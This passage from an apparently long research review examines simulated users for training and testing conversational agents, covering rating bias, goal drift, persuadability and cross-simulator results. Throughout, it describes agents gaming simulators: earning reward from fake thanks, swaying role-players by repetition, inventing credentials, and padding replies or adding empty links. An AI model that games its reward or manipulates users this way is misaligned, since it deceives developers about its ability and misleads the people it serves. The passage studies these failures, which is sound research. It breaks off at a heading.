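For training, a simulator that checks facts has an advantage: an agent would earn less from it by endorsing false beliefs than it would from many people. But the agent could also come to rely on the user to catch its mistakes, and people catch fewer of them. (Whether users who object go on to change their minds is a separate question.)

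### Generous ratings

In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 answered the survey about the same conversations that people had rated. Its average rating was 1.11 points more favorable than people's on whether the agent seemed human, which had three possible answers, and 0.83 points more favorable on willingness to use the agent again, which had five. It rated task completion slightly less favorably than people did.

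Generous ratings from simulated users distort training when a failed conversation is rated nearly as high as a good one, because the agent then has little reason to avoid the failure. It could even learn to prefer failed conversations that are pleasant over successful ones that are awkward. Adding a point to every rating would not cause this problem, since it leaves GRPO's comparisons unchanged.

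People reading a transcript also struggle to tell how satisfied the user was. In *ConvApparel*, a language model's satisfaction ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (about 0.17), as did ratings by human outsiders (about 0.16). The model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the outsiders' ratings (0.58). So a simulated user's ratings may be wrong partly because the conversation doesn't show what the user felt, and a better language model could not fully correct that.

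The results of τ-bench's database check also often differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed errors in the database, but others may have accepted a reasonable solution that the check did not allow for.

### A narrower range of users

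A simulator could match people's average politeness and still leave out everyone who is curt. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared the whole distribution of real users' behavior with that of each of 24 simulators. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model then described how the user in each conversation made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background and expressed themselves, and what each message did, such as informing or confirming. The researchers converted these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behavior.

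Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly $Q$ covers $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

If 30% of real users but only 3% of simulated ones are in a cluster of terse users, that cluster adds $0.30\times\log 10$, or about 0.69, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ (real users) from $Q$ (simulated users). This divergence is large when the simulator misses common behavior. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a divergence that is large when the simulator often produces behavior that is rare among people. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint, so it reflects both faults.

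The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The simulator closest to real users on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence from them of 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8B at 0.411, though its training data overlapped with the test, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466. Part of the gap may come from the assistant, because the real users talked to ChatGPT models and the simulators talked to a Qwen model. But all 24 simulators talked to the same assistant, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

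On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It did not reproduce terse, businesslike users who give orders. It also invented very enthusiastic users, full of thanks, greetings and farewells. If a judge model treats thanks as a sign of success, an agent could be rewarded for these users' thanks without having helped them.

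The simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of pairs of simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much less than the divergence between any simulator and people. A cross-simulator evaluation with two such similar models would be a weak test. Mixing two less similar simulators sometimes helped. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence from people on coding to 0.226, still eight times the divergence between groups of people.

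### Losing track of the goal

A simulated customer may also forget what it came for. In an example from *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, a customer accepts a refund in store credit although its instructions rule that out. The study examined about 50 conversations by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and sorted the failures into five types:

| Failure | Share |
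|---|---|
| Forgetting or confusing parts of the goal | 33% |
| Contradicting the instructions, such as by making up a credit card number | 23% |
| Ending the conversation too early or not at all | 21% |
| Running out of turns before raising everything | 12% |
| Pursuing one part of the goal at the expense of the rest | 11% |

The study then split each goal into parts and had a language model track each part through the conversation. Five models of various sizes failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the test. They did worst on rules about how to behave, such as revealing little about themselves.

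If the simulator tends to lose track of its original goal, an agent could be rewarded for offering whatever is easiest to deliver. When the simulator also gives the rating, the store credit would look like a success. Checking the outcome against the original goal would catch the substitution, but it could also penalize an agent for doing exactly what a confused customer asked. According to the study, such simulator errors can produce misleading rewards, though its experiments trained simulators rather than agents.

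### Why assistants make poor users

The usual explanation is that developers train instruction-tuned models to be helpful, and they stay helpful even when playing the person being helped. Chen adds that the training data contain very little real disengagement, such as a one-word brush-off followed by silence.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked inside a model for the tendency of simulated users to act like assistants. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average as the user. This gave a direction in the model's internal state that represents the user's role. The direction pointed modestly away from most of 20 typical assistant traits, including "accommodating" and "cooperative".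 Pushing the model in this direction made its requests shorter and more casual, and raised their rated similarity to a user's from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. In long simulations the model's activity along this direction weakened, so it may have been drifting out of the role.

The push did less to help the simulator leave at the right time. Jeong and colleagues showed the model real eight-turn conversations and asked after each turn whether the user would give up. With the strongest push, it predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it picked the true final turn no more often than before.

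These experiments show that the model represents the two roles differently, but they don't show that instruction tuning caused the problem. Comparing the same model before and after that training gives better evidence. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, the base version of Qwen 3.5 4B, which had only learned to predict text, was closer to real users on writing tasks than the instruction-tuned version. The test covered only one small model and one kind of task. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites similar results from social science and argues that developers could avoid many of these faults by starting from base models.

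The simulator's instructions are also partly to blame. Chen points out that the customer in τ-bench may end the conversation only once its goal is satisfied, so it is not allowed to give up. But better instructions have had mixed results. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Emotional language became rarer, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

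Larger and more capable models don't reliably behave more like people. In the τ-bench study, only the GPT models tended to become better simulators as their general ability rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. Mehri and colleagues found steady improvement with size in only two model families, and Llama 3.1 8B was closer to real users than Llama 3.3 70B. Size helps more with remembering the goal. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the 70B model kept to 90.6% of the parts of its goal, compared with 81.8% for the 8B model. A larger simulator may therefore keep insisting on a cash refund, as its goal requires, but still be unrealistically polite about a poor answer.

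## Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

Users' replies don't always show whether they have changed their minds, because they may object to a claim but still come to accept it, or agree only out of politeness. An agent that tutors, sells or gives health advice succeeds partly by changing what its user believes or decides. If the simulated user it trains with changes its mind too easily, too rarely or for the wrong reasons, the agent learns to persuade the simulator rather than people.

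Persuadability covers how far someone's beliefs move, when they move, and what kinds of message move them. Most studies measure only how far, by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation. In a large study of this kind, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed UK policies by text with an AI system or a human persuader and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The AI systems shifted agreement about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters and about 5 for ordinary people. When the AI had to match the debaters' message length and speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, which suggests that much of its advantage came from supplying more information.

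### People's beliefs, turn by turn

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking when beliefs move during a conversation. A participant reads a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and rates it from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which the researchers allowed to lie, then argues the other side, usually in four short messages, and the participant rates the claim again after each one. Movement is the final rating minus the first, divided by 100, with the sign reversed if GPT-5 argued against the claim, so a positive number always means movement towards GPT-5's side.

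A clustering algorithm split the 84 people who discussed the claim about social media into two groups. One group of 44 barely moved, by 0.04 on average. The other 40 moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average across all 84, about 0.23, is therefore not typical of either group.

The two groups may not be distinct kinds of people, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters and it would have split the participants even if they varied smoothly. They acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far participants' opinions moved in total. Still, a simulated user whose opinion moved by 0.23 in every conversation would match the human average but train an agent poorly. The agent would never encounter someone whose opinion doesn't move, and it would not learn that an early shift can partly reverse.

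### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Moore, Goodman and colleagues also built a simulator that stores a simulated person's beliefs as numbers in a Bayesian network, a set of statements whose probabilities are linked so that a change in one can change the others. The claim about social media might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. The researchers made networks for 27 claims, with an average of three or four supporting beliefs per claim. Each simulated person starts with a chosen level of belief and responds to one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.

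When the simulator receives a message, a language model splits it into arguments and labels each one with the beliefs it supports or undermines and the kind of appeal it makes. A program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

For each argument, the update uses two quantities:

$$f=\frac{\phi\, r}{3},\qquad u=2(p-0.5)$$

The force $f$ depends on the argument's relevance to the belief, $r$, and on its rhetorical strength, $\phi$, which counts only the kind of appeal that this simulated person responds to. The number $p$ runs from 0 to 1 and is above 0.5 if the argument helps the persuader's case, so $u$ is positive for a helpful argument and negative for one that backfires. The program multiplies the odds of the belief by $1+fu$ when $u$ is positive and divides them by $1+f|u|$ when $u$ is negative.

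Suppose the persuader argues that short videos reduce attention span, with a force of 0.5 and $p=0.9$. Then $u$ is 0.8 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, which raises a belief of 0.50 to 0.58. The network passes some of that change on to the claim about social media. If the force is at most 1, a single argument can at most double the odds of the belief it addresses, so beliefs move gradually.

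The simulator represents a theory of how people change their minds rather than a summary of how the participants changed theirs. One language model proposed the supporting beliefs and the links between them, and another supplied the probabilities.

### Persuasion by repetition

Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared their simulator with two role-playing simulators. One had an ordinary prompt, and the other's prompt also described the belief network but let the model decide how to react. All three faced GPT-5 and a program that only repeated, in one sentence each turn, that the proposition was true, or false if the program was arguing against it.

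Both role-playing simulators moved further for the repeater than for GPT-5. In a conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the belief of the simulator with the ordinary prompt went from 0.027 to 0.030 when GPT-5 argued. From the same starting point, the repeater took it to 0.92. The repeater also did well in a separate contest against five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7:

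| Simulator | Movement for the repeater minus movement for GPT-5 | Repeater's rank among six persuaders | Human-likeness out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.076 | 2nd | 64.7 |
| Prompt describing the belief network | +0.098 | 1st | 64.2 |
| Bayesian network | −0.069 | 6th | 81.3 |

Training an agent to persuade either of the role-playing simulators would do little to teach it to argue. If one attempt repeats the claim and another gives evidence, GRPO would tend to reinforce the repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people respond to information. If so, the repetition would be a clear example of simulator exploitation. But PersuasionTrace did not test the repeater on people, who talked only to GPT-5. The Bayesian simulator's resistance to repetition is not evidence about people either, because its first step should give very little force to a bare restatement,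 which contains no reasoning, emotion or credentials.

The role-playing simulators also moved more easily toward some positions than away from them. In one conversation, the simulator whose prompt described the network started with a belief of 0.01 that felons should regain the right to vote and ended at 0.93. When it started at 0.99 and the persuader argued against voting rights, it stayed at 0.99. Over 54 such pairs of conversations, the average gap between the effects of arguing for and against was 0.236 for this simulator, 0.154 for the one with the ordinary prompt and 0.077 for the Bayesian one. An agent could overestimate its own skill and the strength of arguments that worked only because the simulator's political leanings already favored the conclusion.

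The human-likeness scores are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations from each source, along with the belief reports, and rated how human the target seemed. It gave the Bayesian simulator 81.3 and real people 80.0, so a higher score does not always mean more human behavior. GPT-5.4 may have given higher scores to gradual, consistent belief changes, which the simulator's update rule guarantees.

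A more direct test found little difference between the simulators. The researchers gave each simulator a real participant's initial beliefs and compared the final beliefs of the two. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator, 0.145 for each of the others, and 0.151 when another person with similar initial beliefs replaced the simulator. A simulator may have a lower error than another person just by staying close to the average, since individuals vary more. The test also covered only one claim, and Moore, Goodman and colleagues call it a pilot. Their other human samples were small too, with 32 people in the standard condition and nine in the control group.

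### Small shifts and starting opinions

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched every simulated person to a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions of universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, had them read three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six language models then played each participant. The prompt included the person's initial opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and answers to a personality survey.

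Five of the six models showed no clear lean towards one side on average, but they made large errors on individual participants. GPT-5 Mini missed the typical participant's final opinion by 0.82 points, even though its average was only 0.01 points from people's because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The typical error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

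All six models chose the neutral position too often and generally gave too few extreme opinions. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by less. Most people either kept their original opinion or moved a long way from it, and their changes were less predictable than those of the models, which made many one-point shifts. The models also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and these rankings had almost no relation to those made by the people they were simulating, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

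The frequent small shifts would distort training in a way that depends on the reward. If the agent earns reward for any shift, a weak message that leaves most real users unmoved will look effective, which encourages the agent to send it. If the agent earns reward only for a complete change of mind, a message that would convert a few real users may look useless, which would keep the agent from learning to send it.

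The models' failure to predict which comments people find convincing is partly understandable, because the participants disagreed with one another and someone's age and personality may not be enough to predict which comment will convince them. But the models also tended to favor the same comments regardless of whom they were simulating. An agent could therefore find a kind of argument that works on every simulated persona, although no argument works so widely on people. Adding more personas would not help if they all react to the same comments.

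Realistic starting opinions mattered much more than personas. When the models had to infer participants' initial opinions from the rest of their profiles, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final opinions then differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect. A developer who gives simulated users ages, jobs and personalities but no actual opinions may therefore train the agent mostly on moderates. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which even a simulation that begins with real opinions could gradually become less realistic, because each round starts from the opinions the simulator produced in the last one. They tested only one update, so this is a prediction, but errors accumulate the same way in the simulation lemma.

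Larger models tended to make smaller individual errors than others in the same family, but they were not reliably free of directional bias. Pohl and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of post-training. Accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently across them, so the study gives little support to the idea that post-training causes the difference between how models and people update their beliefs.

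### What makes an argument convincing

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same post, in which one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

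The models were right on 54% to 59% of the replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models made about the same number of errors but in different directions. GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80%, whereas the true figure was 50% because of the pairing.

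Some of the disagreement comes from the data, since a reply without a delta may have helped persuade the poster later in the thread, and the models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. This would weaken cross-simulator evaluation.

Chen, Chen and Li examined whether the disagreement came from the wording of the post and reply, the type of claim under debate, or the persuasion strategy. The type of claim made no measurable difference; models agreed with people about as poorly on facts as on values and policies.

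People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words and ideas that were not in their post, while replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. Confident language made a reply more persuasive to people but not to the models, and words such as "we" and "our" made it less persuasive only to the models. An agent trained on such simulators could learn to repeat users' own points, even though a new perspective would be more likely to change a person's mind.

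The researchers classified replies by persuasive strategy, using the classical categories of logic, emotion and credibility. Replies that combined all three persuaded people 57% of the time and the models 66%. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, but there were only about 60 of them, roughly 1% of all replies. Appeals to credibility generally carried more weight with the models than with people. PersuasionTrace offers a little supporting evidence about people, whose views shifted less when GPT-5 relied more on its own credibility. That result came from only 32 people, although a reanalysis of 750 earlier debates gave a result in the same direction. An agent rewarded by a role-playing simulator might therefore learn to invent credentials that persuade people less than they persuade the simulator.

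People and models did share some preferences. Both were more likely to accept long replies and replies with links. These features often accompany good arguments, but an agent could also learn to pad its messages or add links that don't support what it says, and these tactics could work on people as well as on simulated users.

### The right average and the wrong persuader

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model operators that tried to persuade residents to leave their homes as a wildfire approached. The first had only a prompt, and the second also retrieved examples from earlier conversations. The third, also called DiPS, had learned from recorded conversations to choose a persuasion style for each turn, such as empathetic or directive. Each operator talked to residents played by GPT-4o mini and then to people playing the same characters.

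Averaged over the characters, the operators succeeded 74% of the time with both the simulated and the human residents. A developer who compared only these averages would think the simulator excellent. But the operators' results changed places:

| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | Human role-players who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 21 of 27 | 35 of 54 |
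| DiPS | 17 of 27 | 44 of 54 |

DiPS performed worst of the operators in simulation but best with people. The difference was largest for Mary, a 77-year-old with a small dog and no means of driving. DiPS failed with the simulated Mary in all three attempts but succeeded with seven of the eight people who played her. Training on the simulated residents would have pushed an agent away from the approach that worked best with people.

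With people, DiPS beat the plain prompt by only two conversations out of 54, which is at most suggestive evidence that the ranking changed. The participants were also not in danger from a real fire.

Zhang and colleagues then gave each simulated resident an explicit barrier to leaving. Ross, who is stranded in a van with elderly passengers, now insists on a concrete transport plan, and Bob wants to hear why staying is riskier than abandoning his work. With these changes, DiPS had the highest success rate in simulation, at 92%, compared with 88% for the plain prompt and 78% for retrieval. This matches the human ranking, but it doesn't confirm that the new simulator is better, because the researchers made the changes after seeing the human results, improved DiPS at the same time, and did not test the new versions on people.

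### A target that is too hard to move

A simulated target can also ignore things that would persuade a person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target cares about three effects of the proposals, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development, but lacks some of the facts. The target should choose the persuader's favorite if the persuader reveals two particular facts, but a different proposal if the persuader reveals everything. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants before deciding what to reveal.

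The first target was a scripted bot that answered questions honestly, never volunteered information and changed its choice only when the facts gave it a better option. When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, OpenAI's o3 persuaded it in 6% of games, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded in 29%. o3 tended to state facts instead of asking questions. When it was given the bot's knowledge and values, its success rate rose to 65%.

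People were much easier for o3 to persuade than the bot was, even when their knowledge and values were hidden from it. It succeeded in 51% of games with people who had been assigned values like the bot's, and in 43% with people who followed their own values, though the second figure comes from only 23 games. In the experiment with assigned values, the researchers calculated that the bot, given the same information as the people, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of games.

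It would be easy to conclude that o3 had tricked people with rhetoric, but the experiment with assigned values does not show that. People's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better. When two options looked equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, whereas a person might agree to the one the persuader wanted. People also volunteered information that the bot would have kept to itself. (The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games because the person had not started with the best choice for their assigned values, so these were probably unusually careful participants.)

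An agent trained on the bot could learn the useful habit of asking what people want before trying to persuade them. But it would get no credit for building on information that people offer freely or for finding a compromise that requires them to give up nothing. Training on the bot also wouldn't reveal whether the agent had learned to manipulate people, because the bot responds only to facts and is unaffected by emotional pressure or false authority.

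### Too easy in some tests and too hard in others

These results seem to conflict partly because they involve different kinds of target. The bot was hard to persuade because it was scripted to respond only to facts about the proposals. The other simulated targets were language models playing people, and even these were not consistently too easy or too hard to persuade.

One reason is that users can change their minds often without changing them much. Chen's study of the matchmaking service shows this in a sales setting. Among customers who never paid, real customers expressed resistance in 25.1% of their messages and simulated customers in 13.5%. The simulated customers appeared to be considering a purchase in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the real customers, but they were no more likely to decide to buy. Like the simulated participants in Pohl and colleagues' study, they changed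 their minds readily but only slightly. They would be too easy for an agent rewarded for signs of interest, but perhaps not for one rewarded for a decision to buy.

The leap from 0.027 to 0.92 doesn't fit this pattern, but it was an extreme case in a different situation. The repeater addressed the simulator directly for four turns, whereas Pohl and colleagues' models read comments written to someone else. Chen, Chen and Li found that a similar difference had a large effect. When they asked models to predict as outside observers whether the poster would be persuaded, instead of playing the poster, every model became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of replies to about 20%. They suggest that models tend to give in to whoever is talking to them. Whatever the reason, how easily a language model is persuaded depends on the prompt.

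Because GRPO only compares attempts with one another, how often a simulated user gives in usually matters less for training than which messages work better than others. The rate matters at the extremes, though. If an agent succeeds 6% of the time, as o3 did with the bot, about 73% of groups of five attempts will contain only failures, and the agent will learn nothing from them. A simulator that almost always gives in causes the same problem.

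Correcting a simulated user's overall rate of pushback does not necessarily correct how it reacts to what the assistant says. Huang showed GPT-6 Luna real replies from users whose assistant had taken the same stance. Its overall rate of pushback moved closer to people's, but it still pushed back equally often whether the assistant had challenged the user or agreed with them. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published results from social science experiments and reports a similar problem on a wider scale. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed none or the opposite. An agent learns from differences in how users react to its messages, so errors in those differences could lead it towards a message that has no effect on people or even puts them off.

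Developers can hand-code rules that make a simulated user resist persuasion, but the agent can learn to exploit them. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a simulated target becomes permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. This rule would stop an agent from repeating a failed strategy indefinitely, but it could also teach the agent to try each strategy twice and then switch, even with a person who would have been persuaded on the third attempt.

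## Agents that please the simulator but not people or other simulators

Simulated users tend to volunteer too much, stay too long and be persuaded by the wrong arguments. To find out whether an agent learns to depend on these faults, researchers have to train it with one simulated user and test it with another, or with people. A group at Cambridge compared simulated users in this way in 2005. Their user models were so simple that we can see what the agent learned to exploit.

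### Booking flights with three user models

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, trained a spoken dialogue system to collect four flight details: the two cities, the date and the time. It had to obtain each detail and then confirm it, either explicitly ("Did you say London?") or implicitly, by mentioning it in passing. During training it lost a point for every action and gained 20 points for a complete booking.

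All three user models learned from the same 697 recorded dialogues between 97 people and four handwritten booking systems. The bigram model chose the traveler's next move using only the system's last move. The Levin model allowed only pairs of moves that fit the usual course of a conversation, and the Pietquin model added a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction. The system trained separately with each model for 100,000 simulated dialogues.

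In the tests, a system earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 for confirming it, and lost a point for each action. A perfect booking would score a little under 200. The strategy trained on the bigram model averaged 129.9 with that model, 20% more than the best handwritten system. With the Pietquin model as the user, it averaged only 62.9, clearly worse than a good handwritten system. The strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well with the bigram model. Even the 20% advantage was doubtful, because the handwritten systems were scored with real people as users.

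Schatzmann and colleagues traced the drop to the bigram-trained strategy's habit, in many situations, of mentioning a detail, as in "flying to London", without asking a question. In some recorded turns, travelers had replied to such mentions, so the bigram model replied too. The bigram model could not learn that travelers often don't reply when a mention comes without a question. The better models usually gave no reply, and the system lost a point for each turn it spent waiting.

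This is simulator exploitation. A formula computed the score, so no judge model can have caused it. The tests involved no real travelers, but the two models that stayed silent had learned to do so from recordings of real travelers.

A worse problem was that all three strategies asked for too much at once. They opened by asking for all four details, and on average they requested more than 90% of whatever was still missing, compared with 24% to 43% for the handwritten systems. Real travelers asked four questions at once are likely to hang up or give answers that the speech recognizer gets wrong. None of the three user models reflected this, so testing a strategy with a different model could not expose the problem. Schatzmann and colleagues suspect that asking for so much at once partly explains the strategies' high scores.

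They also tested the strategies without a simulator, by measuring how closely each of 643 recorded dialogues resembled a learned strategy and whether the closer ones scored higher. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for bigram. The test also provides little evidence about the four-question opening, because the learned strategies differed from anything in the recordings.

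### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models in 2026 and added a test with people. They started from identical copies of a small assistant, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and trained each copy with a different simulated user. The judges, the grading instructions and the training algorithm stayed the same. All the simulators in the main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

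- The basic role-player wrote all of the user's messages from a prompt.
- The role-player with real openings had the same prompt, but each conversation began with a message that a WildChat user had actually sent.
- The role-player with personas added a randomly chosen persona to the real opening.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from WildChat users' messages, and its conversations also began with a real opening.

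The human study included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers assigned each of 283 participants at random to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read the piece. They then wrote at least five messages. Two unnamed assistants answered each message side by side, and the participant picked the better reply and explained the choice. The conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants, and a tie counted as half a win:

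| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training on about 100,000 conversations with the basic role-player therefore produced no improvement that people could detect. The interval is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but not a large one. Participants liked how thorough the role-play-trained assistant's drafts were, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points. They more often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its writing too long or too literary.

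Participants may have preferred an assistant for reasons other than better writing. One chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator because it had added sections with bold headlines, which may or may not improve a personal statement. Part of the 58.1% could therefore come from a shared vulnerability, such as a liking for replies that look organized.

### The shrinking gain

During training, a developer would have seen no sign that the role-play-trained assistant improved less with other users. Its score from the judges rose 20 points with its own simulator, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The gain was 12 points when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, and there was no detectable gain with people.

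These three results are not on one scale. The study with people measured preferences rather than scores, and Suh and colleagues warn against comparing scores across simulators because some users are harder to satisfy than others. It is safer to compare two assistants that face the same user:

| User in the test | Untrained score | Gain after training with the basic role-player | Gain after training with the fine-tuned simulator |
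|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Another fine-tuned simulator, which neither assistant met in training | 61.1 | 11.9 | 21.7 |

With the basic role-player, the two assistants look equally good. With either fine-tuned simulator, the role-play-trained assistant makes only about 55% of the other's gain. The simulator in the last row learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, so the result does not depend on one set of conversations. (*MIMESIS* reports a similar pattern: agents trained on its simulator, which learned partly from human conversations, outperformed agents trained on GPT-5.5 with all nine simulated users that were new to them.)

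### What the judges may have contributed

It is hard to explain why the assistant gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator but none with people. One possible reason is that the same two models judged the assistant in training and in these tests. If the assistant learned a habit that those models rate highly but people don't like, its score would rise with every simulator.

Suh and colleagues also ran a test called WildBench, using three different judge models. WildBench consists of 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the assistant's last reply. The assistant writes that reply, and the judges compare it with a checklist of about 11 items. Training with the basic role-player raised the share of satisfied items only from 51.1% to 53.6%, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. The small gain from the basic role-player suggests that some of the 12 points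 came from pleasing the original judges. But WildBench tests only one reply per conversation, so it might not measure improvements in how the assistant handles a whole conversation.

The judges cannot be the whole explanation, because they scored every assistant during training. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, using the same judges to score its single replies to real conversation histories. This assistant satisfied 61.0% of the WildBench items and won 63.0% of comparisons with the assistant trained on the basic role-player. It won about half of its comparisons with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. An assistant could therefore learn something useful from the judges' scores, but training on the role-player made those scores less useful.

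Training on single replies, without a simulated user, therefore gave better results on WildBench than training with any of the three role-players. WildBench favors single-reply training because it has the same format. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained on single replies by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant for each combination of simulator and starting model, so luck could have affected individual results. However, when they repeated the main comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order.

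### Openings, personas and size

The two trained assistants in the human study had practiced with simulators that differed in two ways. The fine-tuned simulator imitated real users throughout the conversation, but its conversations also began with real messages, whereas the basic role-player invented its own openings. WildBench makes it possible to separate the two:

| Simulated user in training | Share of WildBench items satisfied |
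|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% |

Real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator, and the other 4.9 come from how the simulated user continues the conversation. Personas recovered 1.1 of those 4.9 points, and in direct comparisons on WildBench, the assistants trained with and without personas performed too similarly to tell apart. Personas helped more clearly in full conversations. With the fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with, they raised the score from 74.7 to 76.8, still well below the 82.8 achieved with fine-tuning.

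No participant compared the assistants trained with real openings or personas. The 50.6% result therefore applies only to the simplest kind of role-playing simulator, though it is also the most common.

Suh and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would make a better role-player. In the version with personas, they replaced the role-player's original model first with Qwen3-14B, which is newer but the same size, and then with Qwen3-32B. The assistants trained with these role-players satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench items, and neither result was a statistically significant improvement on the 57.7% achieved with the original model. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user.

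Size did help the fine-tuned simulator, though only the step to 32 billion parameters was a clear improvement. Assistants trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of items. Even the assistant trained with the 7-billion-parameter version beat the untrained assistant in 67.9% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the largest role-player, which is more than four times as large, did so in 63.3%.

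### Later turns

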